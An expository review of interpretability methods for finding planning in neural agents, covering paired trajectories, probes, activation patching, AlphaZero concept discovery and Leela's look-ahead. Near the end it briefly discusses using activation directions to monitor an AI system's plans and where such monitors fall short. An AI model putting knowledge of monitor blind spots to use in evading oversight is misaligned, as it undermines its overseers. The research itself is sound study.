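# Reading multi-step planning from paired agent trajectories

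## What can a pair of trajectories show that a single activation cannot?

Neural networks now play chess and Go, solve box-pushing puzzles and operate websites. At each step, such a network receives the current situation and outputs an action, but the action alone seldom shows whether the network worked out where it would lead. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have tried to find out by comparing two courses of action that match until one decision and then diverge. They check whether the network's internal activity differs as they would expect if the network were planning. Few studies compare two whole diverging episodes. Most make a similar comparison, such as between two inputs that differ in one detail, or between runs of one input with and without interference.

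An agent in a grid of corridors might reach a fork where the left corridor leads to the goal in six steps and the right one in ten. If the agent turns left, a researcher can put it back at the fork, make it turn right, and then let it act normally. This produces two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) with the same beginning, along with a record of the network's activations at every step of both.

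An agent's left turn at a fork has several possible causes. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a paper on how to study representations of the future in language models, lists three: the agent considered both paths, repeated a stored response to a familiar scene, or followed some local rule. An activation recorded at the fork may well allow a researcher to predict the left turn, but it would do so in all three cases, so it can't show which cause is at work. A second trajectory lets the researcher vary the plan. If some internal activity changes with the plan while everything else stays the same, that activity is a candidate for the plan's representation, though keeping everything else the same is the hard part of the comparison.

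### The tools

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list. For a given input, the numbers at one layer and position are the activations there. A position may be a square of a chessboard or a word in a text. In a network that chooses actions, the final layers usually produce a policy, which gives a probability to every available action. They often also produce a value, which estimates how well things will turn out from the current state. The chess program Leela Chess Zero produces both from the same shared layers (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

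Programs like Leela combine the network with Monte Carlo tree search, a conventional algorithm that builds a tree of possible continuations. In each cycle, the algorithm follows promising moves down the tree, with some allowance for neglected ones, adds a new position at the end, estimates how good that position is, and passes the estimate back up to the moves that led there. After many cycles, the program plays the move that did best in the search. This search is clearly planning, but people programmed it. The open question is whether the network plans on its own, so Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied a single pass from board to move.

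A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. For each possible answer k, it has a list of weights wₖ. It multiplies these with the activations z, adds up the products, and outputs the answer with the highest total. Researchers keep probes simple so that the probe has little room to compute the answer itself. They often also train a baseline probe on the raw input. If the baseline does as well, the first probe's success is no evidence that the network computed the property. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used simple probes and a baseline to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their smallest probes had 160 parameters, and the baseline took only the board as input.

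A successful probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Two kinds of intervention test whether the network uses it. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. "Noising" copies from a run on a corrupted input into a run on the clean input, and shows what breaks the normal behaviour. "Denoising" copies from the clean run into the corrupted one, and shows what restores that behaviour. Steering adds a chosen vector, often the probe's own weights, to the activations, so that z becomes z + wₖ.

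Researchers usually measure the effect of an intervention on a chess network by the log-odds reduction, which is how far the log-odds of the correct move fall after the intervention. If the network gives that move a probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). One patch that Jenner and colleagues tried lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size takes a probability of 50% down to 13%, and one of 90% down to 58%.

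### Planning, look-ahead and rules of thumb

"Planning" has many meanings, so a test for it has to specify one. Bush and colleagues adopted a definition that suits neural networks because it assumes no particular mechanism. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does now. Classical AI, where planning is a search for actions that lead to a goal, and neuroscience both use very similar notions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, have usually also required an explicit model of the world for the agent to consult. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their agent had no built-in world model, and they wanted to know whether it had learned to predict consequences anyway. Their definition covers only planning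 at the moment of decision, so using a world model during training to improve a system's habits does not count.

Look-ahead is weaker than planning. A network looks ahead if it represents moves that may come later and those representations affect the move it makes now. It need not compare one line of play with another. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, and they list as a limitation that they did not test whether the network compares several lines. At the fork, an agent that traces the left corridor to its end and then walks down it has looked ahead. To plan, it must also judge where the corridor leads and be ready to choose the other one instead.

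An agent can follow rules of thumb without looking ahead. A chess network might learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good, from the pattern on the board alone. A network with enough of these rules could play very well, which is why Bush and colleagues set out to exclude "complex learned heuristics" as the rival explanation.

An agent can respond sensibly to the future without simulating it. During training, it may have stored how much each action tends to be worth, or which places it tends to reach from its current position, and it can consult that information when choosing without tracing a route. Sion therefore separates three claims: that the activations have content about the future, that the network constructs or organises that content as it decides, and that the content guides the choice. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Probes give evidence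 about the first claim and interventions about the third. The second is the hardest to test, and it is also the one that distinguishes a planner from an agent that relies on what it stored during training.

### Comparing behaviour at a fork

The practice of following an agent along two alternative trajectories comes from explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to help people understand what an agent will do and why. The research that introduced it did not examine the agent's internals. It was partly motivated by an old observation that someone who asks why p happened usually wants to know why p happened rather than some q they had expected.

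Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, built an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS for comparing two agents. One agent leads, and at every state the program checks what the other would have done. Where the two choices differ, the second agent splits off and plays on alone for a fixed number of steps, five in the game Frogger and ten in a highway-driving simulator. The program then returns it to the fork. Many of these splits are trivial. Two drivers may overtake the same car on different sides and end up in the same place, each having rated the other's choice as poor. Amitai and Amir therefore ranked the splits by how far apart the agents finish, using

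|V(s⁺ₕ) − V(s⁻ₕ)|,

where s⁺ₕ and s⁻ₕ are the states that the two agents reach after h steps and V adds together both agents' estimates of what a state is worth. In their user study, people who watched the resulting clips were better at picking the stronger agent than people who watched a separate summary of each.

*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) applies the method to a single agent, which makes it very similar to the grid example. To create "contrastive highlights", a program records the agent's preferred and second-best actions at every state. It forces the second-best action, lets the agent follow its usual policy for k steps, and rewinds. The viewer sees what the agent did beside what it would have done after the second-best action. In studies with 90 and 50 participants, people judged the agent's priorities more accurately with both these clips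 and a breakdown of the rewards the agent expected than with either alone.

A third version explains a learned reward function, the part of a trained system that scores behaviour. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, pair a stretch of behaviour with an alternative from the same starting state and show the average reward of each. One of their methods, "deviate and continue", departs from the original for a few actions and then returns to the policy. They say that the rewards in an informative pair should differ, but the trajectories should otherwise stay close. The trajectories should also start where the choice matters and be short, plausible for the policy, and unlike the pairs already shown. Much of this advice also applies to choosing pairs to record activations from.

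None of these methods can distinguish an agent that plans from one that acts from habit, and they were not designed to. An agent that turns left at every fork by rote produces the same two clips as an agent that traced both corridors before choosing. The clips show what follows from each action, but not what the agent computed before taking it.

### Why the difference starts at zero

The obvious next step is to record activations along both roads. Write s for the state at the fork, a⁺ for the action the agent prefers and a⁻ for the alternative. Taking a⁺ and then letting the agent carry on gives the states s₁⁺, s₂⁺ and so on, and taking a⁻ gives s₁⁻, s₂⁻ and so on. The two sequences form a branch pair, and the fork is their branch point. At some fixed layer, let zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ be the activations after t steps, and let

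Δₜ = zₜ⁺ − zₜ⁻

be their difference. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, work with comparisons of this form, between lines that a chess program's search preferred and lines that it passed over.

The most interesting moment is t = 0, the fork itself. The agent has not yet moved, and if it has a plan, the plan is at work now. Unfortunately the comparison is empty at exactly this point. A trained network is a fixed function f. Its activations at the fork depend on the current input s and, if the network has a memory, on the history h that it carries with it. Both trajectories share s and h, so

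Δ₀ = f(s, h) − f(s, h) = 0.

The difference is zero in every layer, whether the agent has a full map of both corridors in its activations or only a single rule about left turns. Even a bigger probe cannot tell the two recordings apart at the fork, because they are the same list of numbers. The zero follows from the set-up, so it is not evidence against planning. Sion states the premise that the complete input constrains the activations of a deterministic model, and the experiments in the same paper support it. In Gemma-4-31B, an open language model from Google, 20 replays were identical to the last bit.

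Random sampling does not make Δ₀ non-zero. A language model that receives the same text twice may write different next words, but the random draw happens after the network has computed its probabilities. Two samples therefore have the same activations up to the first word where they differ, apart from rounding differences between machines, which have nothing to do with plans. Different histories would make Δ₀ non-zero, but then the two trajectories would no longer branch from the same point.

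One step later there is a difference, and at least part of it is of the wrong sort. Suppose that the activations split neatly into a part u that records the situation and a part v that records the plan p. Then

Δ₁ = [u(s₁⁺) − u(s₁⁻)] + [v(p⁺) − v(p⁻)],

and the researcher observes only the sum. In the grid, the agent now stands to the left of the fork in one recording and to the right of it in the other, with different walls around it. An agent without any plan has nothing in the second bracket and can still show a large Δ₁. The first bracket will often grow as the roads diverge further.

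Averaging over many forks removes features specific to particular corridors, but not those that regularly accompany the better path. Many of these are separate from the plan, such as being nearer the goal. A deeper problem is that the plan of a network without memory, if it has one, is a function of the state, so it can never change while the state stays the same. The clean split into u and v was also a generous assumption.

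### Three ways round

In an edited pair, the two trajectories differ in the input rather than the action. The researcher changes one detail so that the best plan changes, then compares the activations before the agent moves. In the grid, the researcher could add a wall near the far end of the left corridor, where it would not affect a rule based only on the squares next to the fork. The agent stands on the same square in both recordings, but the activations at the fork can now differ because the inputs do.

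A pair's usefulness depends on the choice of edit. Jenner and colleagues compared chess positions that differ by one small change, such as an added or missing piece, because a large change would alter activations all over the network and reveal nothing specific about look-ahead. They generated many small random changes and kept those that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but a small effect on the output of a smaller, weaker version of the network, reasoning that such edits should mostly not affect shallow rules. That seems right, but the stronger network may also have better rules of thumb than the weaker one, and this filter would not exclude edits that affect those rules.

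A drawback of edited pairs is that the inputs differ, so the network has to register the edit somewhere. One of Sion's experiments shows how much care this requires. The model reads a written description of a small branching world and picks one of two first actions. Its choice is the same in two versions of the world, but the unchosen branch leads next to place B in one and place C in the other. Some other rules in the description also differ. The late-stage activations that stand for B and C are nevertheless identical across the two versions. A decoder that uses only what stays the same must give the same answer for both versions. Since the right answers differ, it can be right for at most one version of each pair, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

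A score clearly above that would require activations that respond to the edit. The actual score was 52.1%, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.18), but Sion does not take it as proof that the model represents nothing about the alternative path. A high score would also have been ambiguous, because the prompt states the changed rules and a model can encode a rule without working out the path that follows from it.

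In an intervention pair, the researcher runs the network twice on the same input, once normally and once with altered activations, so any difference in output comes from the alteration. Patching in chess combines this with an edited pair, since the researcher copies in an activation from the network's run on the edited board.

Bush and colleagues ran a simpler steering experiment in Sokoban levels that closely resemble the fork in the grid. A short path and a long path lead to the region with the boxes, and the agent normally takes the short one. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never steps here" to the squares of the short path, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they did this at the network's third layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time. With vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, it did so 27.8% of the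 time, and the rate varied very widely from one probe to another.

An intervention may put a network into a state it would rarely reach on its own, so the result may not reflect how the network normally operates. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes an example in a Sokoban network. The researchers wrote two complete routes for a box into the network's starting state, one of 7 steps and one of 13. The network kept the longer route, which had the stronger activations, and deleted the shorter one. Without the intervention, the same network usually settles on the shorter route, because its plans grow one square at a time and a short route connects sooner. The intervention showed something about how the network chooses between routes, but using it to predict the network's normal behavior would have given the wrong answer.

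A within-pass comparison needs only one run on one input. It works where the network represents both candidate actions before choosing one, for instance because the input mentions them. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They averaged the activations over each product's mention in the prompt, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear probe on the difference to predict which product was better to click.

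"Better" here means a higher action value, the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then continuing under the policy π:

Q^π(s, a) = E[return | s, a, then π].

Luo and colleagues estimated it by sampling 40 continuations for each product. Rollouts from after the branch point supply the correct answers, and the probe has to predict them from activations before that point. This avoids the zero because the subtraction is between two places in one run, rather than the same place in two runs.

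Comparing activations for two products can still confuse the situation with the plan, because the activations reflect differences in the products' descriptions as well as in their value. A product whose description repeats the shopper's request is likely to be a good buy, so Luo and colleagues compared their probe with a simple word-overlap score, which was already a strong predictor. The probe's target is also a limitation, because an action value is a single number that does not specify the steps that would follow. A network might represent that value because it traced what each click would lead to, or because it learned in training which products tend to satisfy which requests, and a probe that reads the number cannot show which explanation is correct.

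## How does one extract a concept from the lines AlphaZero chose and rejected?

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and now plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, so each decision yields many branch pairs, each made up of the line the search chose and a line it rejected from the same position. Schut and colleagues used these pairs to look for chess ideas that the program has and human players lack. They wanted to teach the ideas to grandmasters, not to find out whether the network plans, but theirs is the clearest attempt so far to compare a network's activations along two diverging lines.

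Earlier research had looked for concepts that humans already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. But these probes need labelled examples, so they can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. Schut and colleagues wanted a method that works without labels and finds what they call dynamic concepts. A static concept is present or absent in a single position, whereas a dynamic concept appears over a sequence of positions and gives a reason for playing that sequence.

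### From a search tree to inequalities

After AlphaZero searches from a position, its chosen rollout is the sequence of T later positions in which each side plays the moves the search rates best. An inferior rollout is another path through the same search tree, with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. The researchers run the network on every position in both rollouts and record the activations at one layer, zₜ⁺ for the chosen rollout and zₜ⁻ for the inferior one.

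They represent a concept as a vector v with one weight for each activation in the layer. A position's score is the weighted sum v·z, as in a linear probe. The method looks for a v that scores the chosen line at least as high as the inferior line at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising it pushes most weights to zero, which suits the researchers' definition of a concept as a "unit of knowledge" with nothing irrelevant in it. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall, and standard software can find it.

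Schut and colleagues consider three reasons why the search might choose a line. In active planning, the line increases something, such as the activity of the player's pieces. In prophylactic planning, as chess players call it, the line avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. The choice may also be arbitrary, because the two lines are about equally good. For a prophylactic plan, the researchers reverse the inequality, so that the concept must be weaker along the chosen line.

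This reversal adds nothing mathematically, though, because if v solves the active problem, then −v solves the preventive one with weights of the same size. The optimisation therefore can't determine whether AlphaZero was pursuing active pieces or avoiding passive ones, so someone has to decide afterwards by looking at the positions.

To remove arbitrary choices, the researchers ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), used a gap of 0.20 in the value estimate, a gap of 10% in visits, or both, and rollouts of 5 and 10 steps. This filter makes it likely that the search chose one line over the other for some reason, though the reason may be very simple.

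A single inferior line would leave a huge number of possible vectors, so the researchers add others that branch off from the chosen line later. One may differ from the first move, another from the second, and so on. The latest branches start about five steps before the end, so that every inferior line has time to develop. Lines that branch off late share their early moves with the chosen line and reach more similar positions, which rules out some accidental differences.

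### A small example, and a missing condition

As printed, the optimisation has a trivial solution. If every weight in v is zero, every position scores zero, and all the inequalities hold because 0 ≥ 0. No other vector has a smaller ‖v‖₁, so the zero vector is always the best answer, whatever the two lines look like. The usual repair is to require a margin:

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ + 1.

The constraints in the published article allow the zero vector. Schut and colleagues evidently excluded it, since they found usable vectors, but in the appendix to the earlier version they mention only a standard solver from the optimisation package cvxpy. Someone repeating the study would have to choose a condition that excludes the zero vector, and different conditions could give different vectors.

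With a margin of 1, the method is easy to follow in a layer with three activations and two lines of two steps:

| Step | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 5, 2) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |

The third activation does not work on its own, because it is lower on the chosen line at step 1 and higher at step 2. Either the first or the second would work alone. A weight of 1 on the first activation gives margins of 1 and 2. A weight of 0.5 on the second gives a margin of exactly 1 at both steps, so the method returns v = (0, 0.5, 0). The chosen positions then score 2 and 2.5, and the inferior positions score 1 and 1.5.

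The second activation was chosen because its smallest difference was larger, so a smaller weight was enough. This doesn't necessarily mean it is more related to the plan. It may represent a threat AlphaZero was preparing, or just the colour of the square a bishop stands on.

### Why a good fit proves little

AlphaZero's layers are far larger than the one in the example. Layer 19, one of two that Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts, has 16,384 activations. With that many activations, some vector will almost always separate the two lines.

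Suppose there are n comparisons in a layer with D activations. Write each difference zₜ⁺ − zₜ⁻ as a row of a matrix A, with n rows and D columns. If the rows are linearly independent, which is possible only when n is no larger than D, the equation

Av = b

has a solution for every list of numbers b. Setting every entry of b to 1 gives a vector that scores each chosen position exactly 1 higher than its rival. But a researcher could also toss a coin for each comparison and set that entry to 1 or −1. There is a vector for that b too, so the fit would succeed just as well if someone had shuffled the labels "chosen" and "inferior".

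There are far fewer comparisons than dimensions in the activations. With rollouts of 10 steps and one inferior line branching off at each of the first five steps, there are 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 comparisons, excluding the positions that both lines share. The activations that Schut and colleagues recorded at layer 19 on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games didn't fill the whole layer, but they still spanned 8,269 dimensions, about 200 times the number of comparisons.

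The vector's sparsity isn't informative either. With a margin, the problem is a linear programme. If a linear programme of this form with n inequalities has a solution, it has an optimal one with at most n non-zero weights. Forty comparisons would therefore give a vector with at most 40 non-zero weights out of 16,384, even if the labels were random.

Next, the researchers look for other positions where the same vector satisfies the inequalities, which they call prototypes of the concept. Finding prototypes is also weak evidence, because a large collection of games would contain plenty of them even for a meaningless vector. A random vector has an even chance of satisfying each inequality, so if the steps were independent it would satisfy all five in one position out of 32, or all ten in one out of 1,024. The real rate should be higher, because neighbouring positions in a line are very similar.

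### Features that fail on new positions

Two later studies suggest that this is a practical problem. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the search for dynamic concepts to Leela Chess Zero, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Poupart divided a dictionary of 2,048 features into two parts, training one to represent what the better and worse lines share and the other to represent what differs. The autoencoder's input was the activations at the starting position together with those at a later position on one of the lines.

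Poupart trained it on lines from 200,000 boards and tested it on lines from another 20,000. A linear probe then used the features to predict whether a position came from the better line. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of true cases it found, was 0.578. Guessing would give about 0.5 if the two kinds of position were equally common. The features meant to differ scored 0.566, only slightly better than the 0.537 for those meant to be shared. Some features had become what Poupart calls look-up tables, active almost everywhere on the boards of one trajectory and inactive on others. Given the separability argument, we would expect this from a method so flexible in what it can fit.

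Poupart's result doesn't refute Schut and colleagues, because the two studies built their pairs differently. Poupart sampled lines using the network's outputs, without a full tree search, and describes no minimum gap in value between the better and worse lines. Many of the "suboptimal" lines may have been nearly as good as the optimal ones, and no probe could separate those reliably. The features also describe individual squares, so a property of the whole board could be hard to detect. But the low score shows that a method can produce features that look meaningful in selected examples, such as one for threats by rooks, without finding much that distinguishes better lines in general.

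In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) found a similar problem in explanations written by language models. They took 100 positions from master games and used the chess engine Stockfish to generate continuations after the best move and after a weaker one. They gave a language model four resulting positions of each kind, and it proposed properties that were true after the best move and false after the weaker one.

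Press and Golubev then tested each property on positions that the model had not seen, including "nearby negatives". To make one, they follow a good continuation for a while and then play a weaker move that loses the advantage. The resulting board looks much like the good ones but lacks the reason for preferring them. In one case, the property "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original sets well but was still true of a nearby negative, which showed that it identified the line and had little to do with why the line was good.

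A property's score is its lowest accuracy on three groups: good positions, ordinary negatives and nearby negatives. With direct prompting, the eight language models averaged between 3.1% and 17.3%. Press and Golubev's method, which first collects properties that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, raised the best average to 29.6%. Each group has eight test positions, so random guessing would average about 35%. The models scored lower because their properties were often consistently wrong about the nearby negatives.

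The inferior lines that leave AlphaZero's chosen line at later steps are quite similar to nearby negatives, but Schut and colleagues used them to fit the vector, while Press and Golubev kept theirs for the test. Adding 30 comparisons to the fit does little to prevent an accidental solution when the vector has 16,384 weights. The same comparisons in new positions would be a much harder test.

### Tests on labelled concepts

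Because a good fit alone was not enough, Schut and colleagues checked their method in several ways, including on concepts that people had already labelled. In the earlier version, they fitted vectors to some labelled positions and tested them on others. A vector that exploited accidents in the first set would fail on the second, so success shows that the optimisation can recover a real concept from limited data. It doesn't show that the optimisation can do the same from one unlabelled pair of lines.

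Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested sparse concept vectors on a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used six labelled concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. On held-out positions from ordinary chess, the vectors were right 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the concept. Accuracy was 71% to 77% when the same vectors were applied to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start.

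Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drop may partly be due to the vectors, though, because the researchers had fitted them only to ordinary positions. Vectors fitted directly to Chess960 positions did no better overall, but the researchers had only 40 such positions per concept to fit them to.

The vectors' accuracy was highest in the early layers, close to the board input, and typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. This matters for AlphaZero because Schut and colleagues searched its late layers, 19 and 23, which they expected to hold complex concepts and which have more influence on the move. AlphaZero is a different network, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, tests on familiar concepts give the least reassurance in the layers most likely to hold unfamiliar ones.

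In the earlier version, Schut and colleagues also used amplification as a check. This is a form of steering that strengthens a concept vector in the activations. Of their checks, only this one could show that the network uses the direction when it chooses a move. The others test the vector itself or the positions it selects. The main text of the published article reports no amplification of the vectors behind the grandmasters' puzzles.

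### Teaching a weaker network

For concepts without labels, Schut and colleagues relied mainly on a test they call teachability. They reasoned that if a vector represents useful knowledge, another player should be able to learn that knowledge from the vector's prototypes.

The student is a copy of AlphaZero's network saved partway through training. The researchers choose the latest copy whose top move matches the finished network's on less than 20% of the prototypes. This student can play chess but has apparently not learned the concept. The researchers randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set. They train the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on the training set, then measure how often the two networks prefer the same move on the test set.

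The student that learned from prototypes improved significantly more than another copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Because the test positions were new to the student, memorising the training positions can't explain its improvement.

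The test answers part of the separability objection. If a vector had captured only accidental features of one pair of lines, its prototypes should have little in common, and studying some of them should give no special help with the rest. Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would not lead to improvement, and their earlier appendix includes a baseline with random concepts.

However, students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions, so at least part of the benefit was not specific to the concept. The prototypes may have been generally more instructive, perhaps because they come from positions with a clear difference between a good line and a bad one.

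Selecting the student in this way removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the requirement that the student agree with the finished network less than 20% of the time, so it does not measure how many concepts were impossible to teach. A concept could presumably be removed because every usable student already played its positions too well.

The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they weren't novel. They had recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on games between human grandmasters, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They rebuilt every concept vector separately from each set, using the same number of directions from both in each comparison, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. Together the two filters leave about 17 of every 1,000 vectors.

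The novelty filter has some basis in the data. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and the human games 7,857, although the board inputs were no more varied in AlphaZero's games. But the vectors came from AlphaZero's lines, which may well bias the comparison towards AlphaZero's directions. The filter also does not test for planning, because an idea can be unfamiliar to humans without involving any foresight by the network.

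### Teaching grandmasters

In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles made from prototypes. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and last rounds and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

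Two of the puzzles illustrate what the players had to learn. In one, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better in the resulting position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. Without that pawn advance, White would be lost. In the other puzzle, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but admit it is hard to say exactly what the two positions share.

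| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

All four players improved, together solving 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. The raw counts for the fourth player give a gain of 9 points, not 6. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that total seems to include a second viewing of the initial puzzles, so each score is based on 12 to 16 answers.

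Of the 13 concepts tested, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small if it describes the variation between concepts. Because players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average would still be more than twice its standard error, so the improvement probably isn't just luck, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

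A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Nobody studied an equal number of AlphaZero's other puzzles and then took the same final test, so the players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned only that the answer tends to be a strange quiet move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players this strong, who look for unobvious ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept. That description fits, because the scores make it plausible that the vectors pick out positions from which a person can learn something, but not that each vector corresponds to one distinct idea.

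### The network's plan or the search's preference?

The vectors come from the network's activations, but AlphaZero's search determines which lines count as chosen and which as inferior. The search also runs the network on every position along those lines, so researchers can record activations for a position five moves ahead without the network having to predict it from the current one.

The method would work even on a network with no foresight. Suppose someone replaced AlphaZero's network with a formula that computed a value and a policy from many hand-written measurements of the current board, such as the number of pieces, open files and attacked squares. The optimisation would still find a vector that separated the chosen lines from the rejected ones. If the search favoured lines that win material, a count of material might be enough to separate them.

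Poupart's inclusion of the starting position doesn't avoid this problem, because the two lines in a pair have identical activations there.

A better argument for foresight in the network is that it was trained to predict the moves the search would favour, so it may have absorbed some of what the search discovers. The inequalities also have to hold from the first step. In the bishop puzzle, the queen sacrifice comes several moves after the bishop reaches g5. If the network's activations already marked the position with the bishop on g5 as promising in the relevant way, they would contain something about the future of that line. But a fitted vector satisfies the early inequalities as easily as the late ones, and the researchers select prototypes for satisfying them all. It would be more convincing if a vector fitted only to the late positions of some lines also separated the early positions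 of new lines. Even then, the network might have learned that such positions tend to turn out well without representing the moves that follow.

None of this conflicts with Schut and colleagues' aim, since a teacher can use a vector that finds instructive positions whatever the network computes. It is more of a problem for using such vectors to monitor an AI system. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a LessWrong post, relates the study to representation engineering, in which researchers use directions in a network's activations to monitor and control its behaviour. To detect a plan before the system acts on it, a monitor has to read the activations at the branch point, but these vectors come from later positions. To find out whether the network itself looks ahead, a researcher needs to switch off the search, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

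## Does a chess network represent the moves it will play later?

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on difficult tactical puzzles with its search switched off. They found information in the network about the move it would play after the opponent's reply, and disturbing this information made Leela less likely to choose the right move now. They used edited pairs and intervention pairs, so the network only received the position at the branch point or a slightly altered copy of it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) then applied the same methods to longer lines and to positions with two good lines.

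Leela plays well even without search. A bot that chooses its moves directly from the policy of a slightly smaller version has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best humans.

Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela that is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A language model has a separate set of activations for each word or part of a word, and Leela has one for each of the 64 squares. Leela's final stage scores a move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers might also store future moves in the activations at those moves' squares. If so, researchers would know which activations to examine for a move that hasn't been played yet.

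In both studies, a "move" is one turn by one player. The player whose turn it is makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second, so a result about the seventh move is about that first player's fourth turn.

### Hard puzzles and small edits

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. To remove the easy ones, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, since the third move can't be predicted if the second could be almost anything. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

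The experiments used only puzzles that Leela solves, because the methods check for one particular line, and a network that fails a puzzle could have followed any of many wrong ones. This selection means the experiments can't establish how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) later reported similar results on puzzles where the same network overrides the winning move, so look-ahead isn't limited to the puzzles it solves.

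For each puzzle, a program then tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square, one change at a time. A typical position allowed a few hundred legal edits. The program kept an edit only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. The second condition removed edits that obviously spoiled the move, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks its target square.

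The program also rejected edits that made the position much better for the player, because these often just create a more attractive move, such as taking an undefended queen. From the remaining edits, it chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

### The square of a move not yet played

In one puzzle, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The edited board differs from the original on h6. Any piece on that square would block the rook's check, so the knight sacrifice would no longer work.

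Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the edited board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the input boards differ only there. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers it came from g6, because the network's final stage scores the knight's move from the activations there.

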